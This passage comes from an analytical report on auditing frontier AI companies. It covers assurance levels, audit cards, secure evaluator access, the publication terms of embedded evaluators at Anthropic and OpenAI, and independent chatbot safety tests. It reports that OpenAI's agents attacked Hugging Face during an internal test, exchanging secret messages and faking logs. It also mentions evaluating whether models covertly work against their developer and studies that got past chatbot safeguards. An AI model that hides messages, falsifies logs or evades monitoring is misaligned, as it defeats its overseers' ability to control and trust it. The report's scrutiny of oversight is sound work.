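Even with complete access to one model, an auditor learns little about a company's other models or whether its staff follow its rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing the company as a whole. An accurate audit of a chatbot can still mislead people about the company, which might run a less guarded version internally, loosen a filter a week after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues' proposed audits would also cover emotional dependence and self-harm, which the American frontier AI laws leave out.

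They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which state how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Assurance level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through black-box queries, some internal documents and interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
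| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Several systems with grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems in whatever they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models with white-box access, and any process or decision | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

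A first-level auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A second-level auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. It would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs to check that customers were getting the model it had audited. A mismatch would be a problem much like the falsified responses in the second experiment.

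Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but the auditors largely assume that the company is not trying to deceive anyone. A third-level auditor would drop much of that assumption and, for example, track how the company used its computers, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing computing time. The fourth level is for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

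Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company with $500 million in revenue, but they could be a serious burden for a smaller developer. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if companies bought more audits. However, they make only modest claims about what a cheap audit can show, which one would not expect if they were trying to sell audits.

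In January 2026 they regarded the first level as the best anyone had achieved, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report among its first examples. Most assessments fell short of it because they tested a model once and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. They recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought the second could be ready by mid-2026 and the third perhaps by early 2027, with heavy investment.

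At least one important case since then fell well short of the second level. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved. This was an urgent investigation of one incident, not a full audit, but querying the model would presumably have helped them test their explanations of what it did.

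### Audit cards

A finding of "no dangerous abilities" is weak evidence if the auditors had three days with the public chatbot, and much stronger if they had three months with its internals. Readers therefore need to know how much time and access the auditors had. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of the circumstances of an audit, either as a separate document or as a section of a system card. It covers who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

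A card for the invented biology test might state that two virologists and an engineer tested the helpful-only version for 15 working days and could not fine-tune it. It might also state that the company chose and paid them, and that their finding would no longer apply if the company connected the model to laboratory software. These facts would help a reader decide how much weight to give the result without revealing a dangerous detail or a trade secret.

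Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. Only seven included any information about the auditors' access, computing power or time, and none covered these thoroughly. Three reports described how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None explained what would make the findings out of date. Only two of the 21 laws and standards the researchers checked required or recommended disclosing the auditors' access.

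The survey graded what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were, so a careful evaluator who wrote little would have scored badly. Filling in a card also takes time, which matters if an evaluator has only a week. And readers still have to trust that the card is accurate.

### How companies can let auditors in safely

Companies have good reasons to worry about deeper access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes seven risks. Someone could steal a model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. Sensitive material could leak by accident, an attacker could steal an evaluator's login, and an account could stay open after the evaluation has ended. Google supported the project, which drew on 39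 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI companies.

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access adds to these risks. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because tampering can persist and affect everyone who uses the model later. Permission to read the weights creates a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries are among the least risky, but a competitor can still use a model's answers to train a copy. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. That wouldn't have required an evaluator's privileges, so refusing black-box access to a few vetted evaluators would do little to prevent such copying.

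The ratings are expert judgements, and the report acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of its real examples involve evaluators. In the closest one, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending researchers a copy of a model, but a much weaker one against letting them study it on the company's own computers.

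Under "structured access", evaluators use a special interface to fine-tune a model or view some of its internals, while the weights stay on the company's servers. For the most sensitive material, they can work at the company's offices on monitored computers. Simpler precautions include setting accounts to expire automatically, logging each session, and granting only the access a test requires. Hurel and colleagues assign responsibility for the technical controls to the developer, and for most of the others to the developer and evaluator jointly.

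A more ambitious method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a test without letting either side see the other's data. This would protect the company's model and hide the auditor's questions from the company, which might otherwise train its next model to do well on them. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried the approach with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

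None of these methods can control what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They also warn that even grey-box access can reveal details of a model's design through log-probabilities. They still think companies can manage most of the risk with measures that other industries already use, although supervising evaluators would take staff time.

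Inconsistent terms make these arrangements harder to negotiate. The RUSI report adopts the three access levels but puts a model's raw written reasoning in the second, while Charnock and colleagues include written reasoning in the first. Brundage and colleagues let auditors at their lowest level see a model's raw scores for each possible next word, which count as grey-box access under the three-level scheme. A company and an auditor could therefore agree on "black-box access" and expect different things, so it would be better for the contract to list exactly what the auditor may see and do.

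## Who decides what outside evaluators may publish?

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company, usually for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. A contract with the company largely determines what the evaluator can tell the public. It might let the company block a report, change its conclusions or remove evidence. Much of the argument in 2026 was about which of these powers the companies had promised to give up. Anthropic and OpenAI now mostly let experienced evaluators state their own conclusions, but both can still remove confidential evidence, which can leave readers unable to check those conclusions.

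### From the Hugging Face attack to the September pledges

Interest in embedded evaluators grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, spend six days investigating seven agreed questions, and kept the right to redact their report. The researchers still publicly disclosed the agents' secret messages and faked logs, so OpenAI evidently didn't use that right to hide all the embarrassing findings.

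The agreed questions may have limited what the public learned more than the redactions did. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they may never find out about something worrying that investigators noticed outside their questions and didn't pursue. Six days also left little time to follow up on anything unexpected.

The companies' pledges followed in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the blogger Brittney Ball (2026) highlighted one of Amodei's reasons, which was that Anthropic's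 system cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Amodei's promise covered only key findings, so a company could keep it and still remove the evidence for them.

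Outside experts replied within the week with their own conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that listed what the companies would have to accept before evaluators began work.

At the end of the month, Apollo Research, one of the organisations hoping to do this work, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when one raises an alarm. No test of the model alone can answer those questions.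 Apollo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the attack illustrates its point, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test.

Companies also made a more official promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As worded in Anthropic's summary, that pledge is much easier to keep than Altman's, because a company could partner with an auditor and show it very little. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its own programme as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord.

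### The October negotiations

While the companies were making these public promises, they were also negotiating privately with evaluators. On 13 October Reuters, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to competitors.

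Another person who knew about earlier dealings with the companies told Reuters that this is hard to resolve because the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the best evidence of whether AI is speeding up a company's research might be a record of which experiments the AI ran and how much computing power they saved, but a competitor would find that record just as useful.

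Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, however, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally removed only confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

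Neither reply contradicts the story's main point, that the companies wanted a say over publication. Anthropic's reply also means that a new evaluator has less freedom than an established one. METR began under similar terms, since Anthropic could have blocked its review of the February risk report. A new firm's mistakes might justify letting the company read a draft and send corrections, but they are a weaker reason to give the company a right of approval, which would also let it block a correct report.

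The two sides also discussed having company staff watch evaluators as they worked, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both ideas would reduce leaks, but an observer in the room would probably make employees less willing to talk about problems. A ban on working at two companies at once would do less harm if it applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, it would prevent METR from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations can compare what the two companies do internally.

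On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions and that the company can't veto them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The reports differ more in tone than in substance, since one mainly covers conclusions and the other details. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it shows the material to evaluators, who give the public evidence and "reasoned conclusions".

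### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how models behave. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more details of their agreements. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the agreements with METR and Goodfire.

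| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | "Employee-like" access, including internal tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results and monitoring records |
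| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What goes wrong in training runs and how to correct it | The models' internal workings, using Goodfire's own software |

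Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and it has provisionally agreed with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring again.

The terms on publication differ more than the announcements might suggest. The next table compares three of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
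|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six staff, with no end date announced in October | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company can ask to remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether a finding depended significantly on it | How the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

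Apollo's agreement is the clearest on unfavorable findings, because it bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction just to avoid embarrassment. A company could still claim, often correctly, that an embarrassing fact is confidential, but the rule gives Apollo something specific to cite in a dispute.

Under an unusual rule in the same agreement, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told an Apollo researcher that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and report it if it found one. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

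The rule has some merit, since one employee can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence. But it means the company may learn what an employee has revealed, and perhaps work out who it was, before the public learns anything. Employees who realise this may say less. Apollo's right to report a refusal would give readers some warning, though they would find a list of refused confirmations hard to interpret without knowing what each was about.

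Transluce faces a different restriction. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. This matters because the case for embedding evaluators depends heavily on dangers that arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on ChatGPT's current models but failed on a more capable internal one, it could publish only the finding about the current models. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

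That committee also hears appeals. Transluce must first take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that doesn't settle the matter. Transluce describes the committee as independent. The committee is further from the dispute than the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is part of the foundation's board, not an outside arbiter such as a court or regulator.

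Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers could learn from the requests what Transluce was worried about. Publishing them also addresses part of the problem in the Hugging Face investigation, where readers could see the agreed questions but not any that investigators might have wanted to add.

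### METR's conclusions and the evidence behind them

METR's work at Anthropic shows what these terms can mean in practice. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of the increase is due to AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models speed up its research could produce more dangerous models before its tests and safeguards catch up. Some researchers fear that the process could reinforce itself, with each model helping to build a more capable successor.

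Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

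METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR estimated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

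Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic now makes 12 extra months' progress, at the old rate, each year, and AI would account for nearly ten of them. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

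Anthropic let METR state these high-level conclusions freely, but it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing risk. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A detailed account of how Anthropic got AI to speed up its research could help others do the same, so this is a serious reason, especially from a company whose chief executive wants the whole industry to slow down. But readers have to trust Anthropic that each redaction served this purpose, because METR can't show them what was removed.

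METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the table and in notes in the text, it described every redaction that was important for its conclusions, although it found some hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret. Readers can therefore see roughly where a conclusion rests on hidden evidence and trust it less if they wish, but they can't check whether that evidence supports it.

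Readers can check some claims more easily than others. The published confidence interval and alternative results suggest that "Anthropic has sped up" is better supported than "Anthropic has doubled its pace". Researchers can also compare the finding with Epoch AI's public index, at least for released models. The 80 per cent guess is much harder to test because it depends on judging what would have happened without AI. Doing that well would require the kind of data that Anthropic treats as commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

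The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Other experts would be most useful in such a case, because they might reasonably have reached a different answer. METR's own staff may not all have agreed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate of a doubling to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

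The assessment still gave the public information missing from Anthropic's public documents. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

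The public sentence expressed much more confidence than the private one, though it was not false. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because a company sets such a threshold to get notice before the risk is high. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the models were so close to the threshold.

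In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) reported that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. Other information persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Readers could follow and judge this argument because they knew how small the staff survey was and what was wrong with its questions.

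In that earlier case, Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing. By November it had no veto over METR's conclusions, yet it removed most of the important evidence, most likely because METR had seen far more sensitive material the second time. Evaluators who see more of a company's sensitive material may therefore reach better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

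Public debate therefore relies more on METR's own judgement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the November assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without human help. Some people in the field have responded by calling for new regulation. Lawmakers who take up the idea will have METR's conclusion and the published figures, but not most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

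### Is OpenAI's pilot "employee-like"?

Transluce says its access at OpenAI "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, although it will see information that outside evaluators generally haven't seen before. Because Transluce signed the agreement and has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, its statement is stronger evidence of limited access than a complaint from a rival or a campaigner.

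Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed. An approved list is likely to include the people who know a system best, but less likely to include a worried engineer from another team, who might also hesitate to speak if the company has to know.

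She also objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Formal documents tend to leave out doubts and disagreements, as the public account of Anthropic's risk estimate did. Messages written at the time can show who raised a concern and what happened next. OpenAI has fair reasons to refuse, because the messages also contain personal matters and commercial plans unrelated to safety. It could partly meet her objection by letting evaluators search particular channels or read the messages about a particular incident.

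Mowshowitz thinks the choice of evaluators is good and the investigations are valuable, and he notes that nobody forced OpenAI to allow them. But he argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's announcement refers to the Accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which looks to him like a retreat to the weaker promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

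In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators and to share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can use a set process to get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, choosing those most important for assessing safety claims.

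The critics seem right about the wording, since an employee wouldn't normally need advance approval to talk to most colleagues or be unable to read their messages. OpenAI argues more persuasively for starting small than for having kept its promise. As far as outsiders know, it has never had so many outside teams working on its premises at once, and a pilot lets it find leaks or misunderstandings before it opens more systems. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though the two sides haven't settled the details. That assessment would support OpenAI's description of the pilot as a first stage, but Mowshowitz's reading will be hard to dispute if the terms stay the same.

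Full employee-level access would not be enough by itself. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Heavy redaction makes tests hard to repeat, because another team needs both the data and the method. Anthropic is in early discussions with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work even if neither could publish the evidence.

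### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

The companies choose which organisations to admit, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about evaluators' independence. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is sensible when people will handle secret models. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a researcher who had criticised it, perhaps by treating the criticism as a conflict of interest.

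Money is the more familiar problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens to use its models, which METR did mostly to analyse data. Transluce and its staff aren't accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. Free computing benefits evaluators, but it is much less likely to influence their findings than a fee that pays their salaries.

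Refusing payment doesn't remove a company's influence, because evaluators also need access. A company that disliked a report could refuse the evaluator further access, which would hurt an organisation whose reputation depends on seeing inside the leading companies. METR's recent experience shows that criticism doesn't always end an evaluator's access, at least at Anthropic. METR publicly judged the company's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it deeper access in the autumn.

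Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. In September it named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. According to The Next Web, Anthropic is paying the firm and said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client's fees, but it also sells services that help other companies use Anthropic's models, so it could have a commercial reason to want those models to look safe.

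Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be a very good way to make a model safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent audit. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still in an awkward position to impartially assess a company that could become its buyer.

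Apollo has a less obvious possible conflict of interest. It offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and one of its questions at OpenAI is whether the company could detect a model working against it. A finding that AI companies need better monitoring could help Apollo's business. This isn't evidence of bias, and an organisation with no monitoring experience would be a poor choice for the job. But unlike the usual conflict, this one favours harsh findings, so readers can't assume that every evaluator will be too lenient.

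OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off" periods. These can deal with a researcher who plans to take a job at OpenAI or a competitor, but OpenAI still selects its own evaluators. Illinois's compulsory audits will have the same weakness from 2028, because the developer will choose and pay the auditor. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list, or companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body distributes. Either would make it harder for a company to favour a lenient evaluator, although companies would still want a way to object to an evaluator with close links to a competitor.

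The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues wanted similar information in an audit card, but AEF-1 also gives readers a minimum to compare those conditions with.

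AEF-1 slightly weakens OpenAI's argument about standards. The company is right that nobody has agreed detailed rules for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices, such as how many employees they may interview or which messages they may read, but it could have used AEF-1 as a starting point. A voluntary standard has limited force while companies can choose among evaluators, because an evaluator that insists on strict terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all refused to work below the same minimum standard, or if governments accepted only assessments that met it.

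## What can independent researchers test, and where can they report what they find?

Anyone with an account can test a commercial chatbot without signing an evaluator's contract, so the company can't redact what they publish. Researchers can use the app, as ordinary customers do, or the API, a paid connection that lets their own software send a model thousands of questions. The API often lets researchers choose a particular version of the model, but it leaves out some of the app's instructions and filters.

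Studies disagree about how much it matters whether a chatbot is tested through its API or its app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the two and concluded that API tests alone can't show how chatbots affect people. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model in 2 per cent of attempts and those of Google's Gemini in 62 per cent. It also found ChatGPT's app safer than its API. But Transluce, which studied users in mental distress, found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners listing crisis services. A filter that blocks openly harmful requests may do little for a user who is gradually losing touch with reality. That could explain part of the disagreement, but not why *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, which also looked at delusions, found such a large gap.

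Independent testers also risk losing their accounts. OpenAI's consumer terms have forbidden users to bypass its safeguards or collect answers automatically, and testers often need to do both. In 2024 the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, which sells an image generator, had banned him after he published evidence that it copied film stills. The company also banned the account he opened afterward.

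Testers often can't tell which version of a chatbot they are using, because companies change models without notice and try new versions on some users. In one test, people from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, posed as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a prompt to choose which of two replies they preferred, because OpenAI was trying out a new version.

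Independent researchers also can't see real conversations. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* attributes much of this ignorance to companies' deliberate secrecy. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) partly got round this by collecting transcripts from people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. They replay up to 20 messages from a transcript to see how another model responds. Because the transcripts come only from people who say they were harmed, they can't show how common such harm is. The researchers also couldn't reliably remove identifying details from longer extracts, although a delusion may build up over hundreds of messages.

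### Transluce's simulated users

In August 2026 Transluce, the nonprofit that OpenAI later took on as an embedded evaluator, published a test of 77 model versions from at least eight developers. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed as difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and the models. Other AI models graded the replies for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach another person. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours, and people labelled some conversations to check the automated grading.

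OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), they scanned users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns rather than the conversations themselves. Google did not supply such patterns, but all three companies gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs. The test was therefore only partly independent of the companies. Anyone could have run the API conversations, but the comparison with real use depended on the companies' cooperation and their own summaries of what users do.

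The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Like OpenAI's under-18 scores, these figures don't estimate how often real users get a bad reply. Transluce also had to test the older models through the API because the companies had removed them from their apps.

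Most of the remaining problems arose when a user presented a crisis as a task. Some models would help write a farewell note, or a story about suicide whose details suggested it was about the user, sometimes while urging the user to seek help. A test that counted only hotline referrals would have marked such a reply as a success.

OpenAI told Axios that the report showed "encouraging progress" and that more work was under way. Anthropic said such reports help show where its safeguards work and where they could improve, and Google said Gemini was continuing to get better. None of the companies promised in these statements to fix a particular fault. Transluce published its transcripts, grades and simulated users, so other researchers can check its judgements without asking the companies for anything. It also published a template of its agreements with the companies.

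### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

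ChatGPT refused sexual and romantic role-play and generally did not give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. The institute was more worried about whether it referred teenagers to sources of help. Before the test, child and adolescent psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, and testers checked what each reply offered.

| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
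|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the third row. ChatGPT was already missing 23 per cent before the launch, and the change amounts to about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on prompts about depression, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent on prompts about drugs and alcohol. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds, so the launch may not have caused any of these changes. The institute also did not measure how often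 its graders agreed.

The institute's test of parental alerts caused the sharpest dispute. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Over weeks of wider testing, the institute received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. It inferred that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how alarming any one conversation is.

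OpenAI replied that most of the alert tests may have finished before the parental controls were active, because the controls start working about three hours after two accounts are linked. It mentioned this delay on a help page only after it had reviewed a draft of the assessment. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. It did not say how many accounts were in each group, so readers cannot tell how much of the finding still holds. Even if OpenAI is right about the cause, the test revealed a delay that parents needed to know about.

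*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's other objections. The institute found that an account registered to a 19-year-old never switched to the teenage version, even when the user claimed to be 13. OpenAI said its age prediction deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. The institute's test lasted seven days, so it can't show that the system fails, but it does show that a 13-year-old could spend a week with weaker protections. The institute also criticised Study Hours, a period set by parents in which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor instead of giving answers, because a teenager can leave it by deleting one word. OpenAI said it intended this flexibility.

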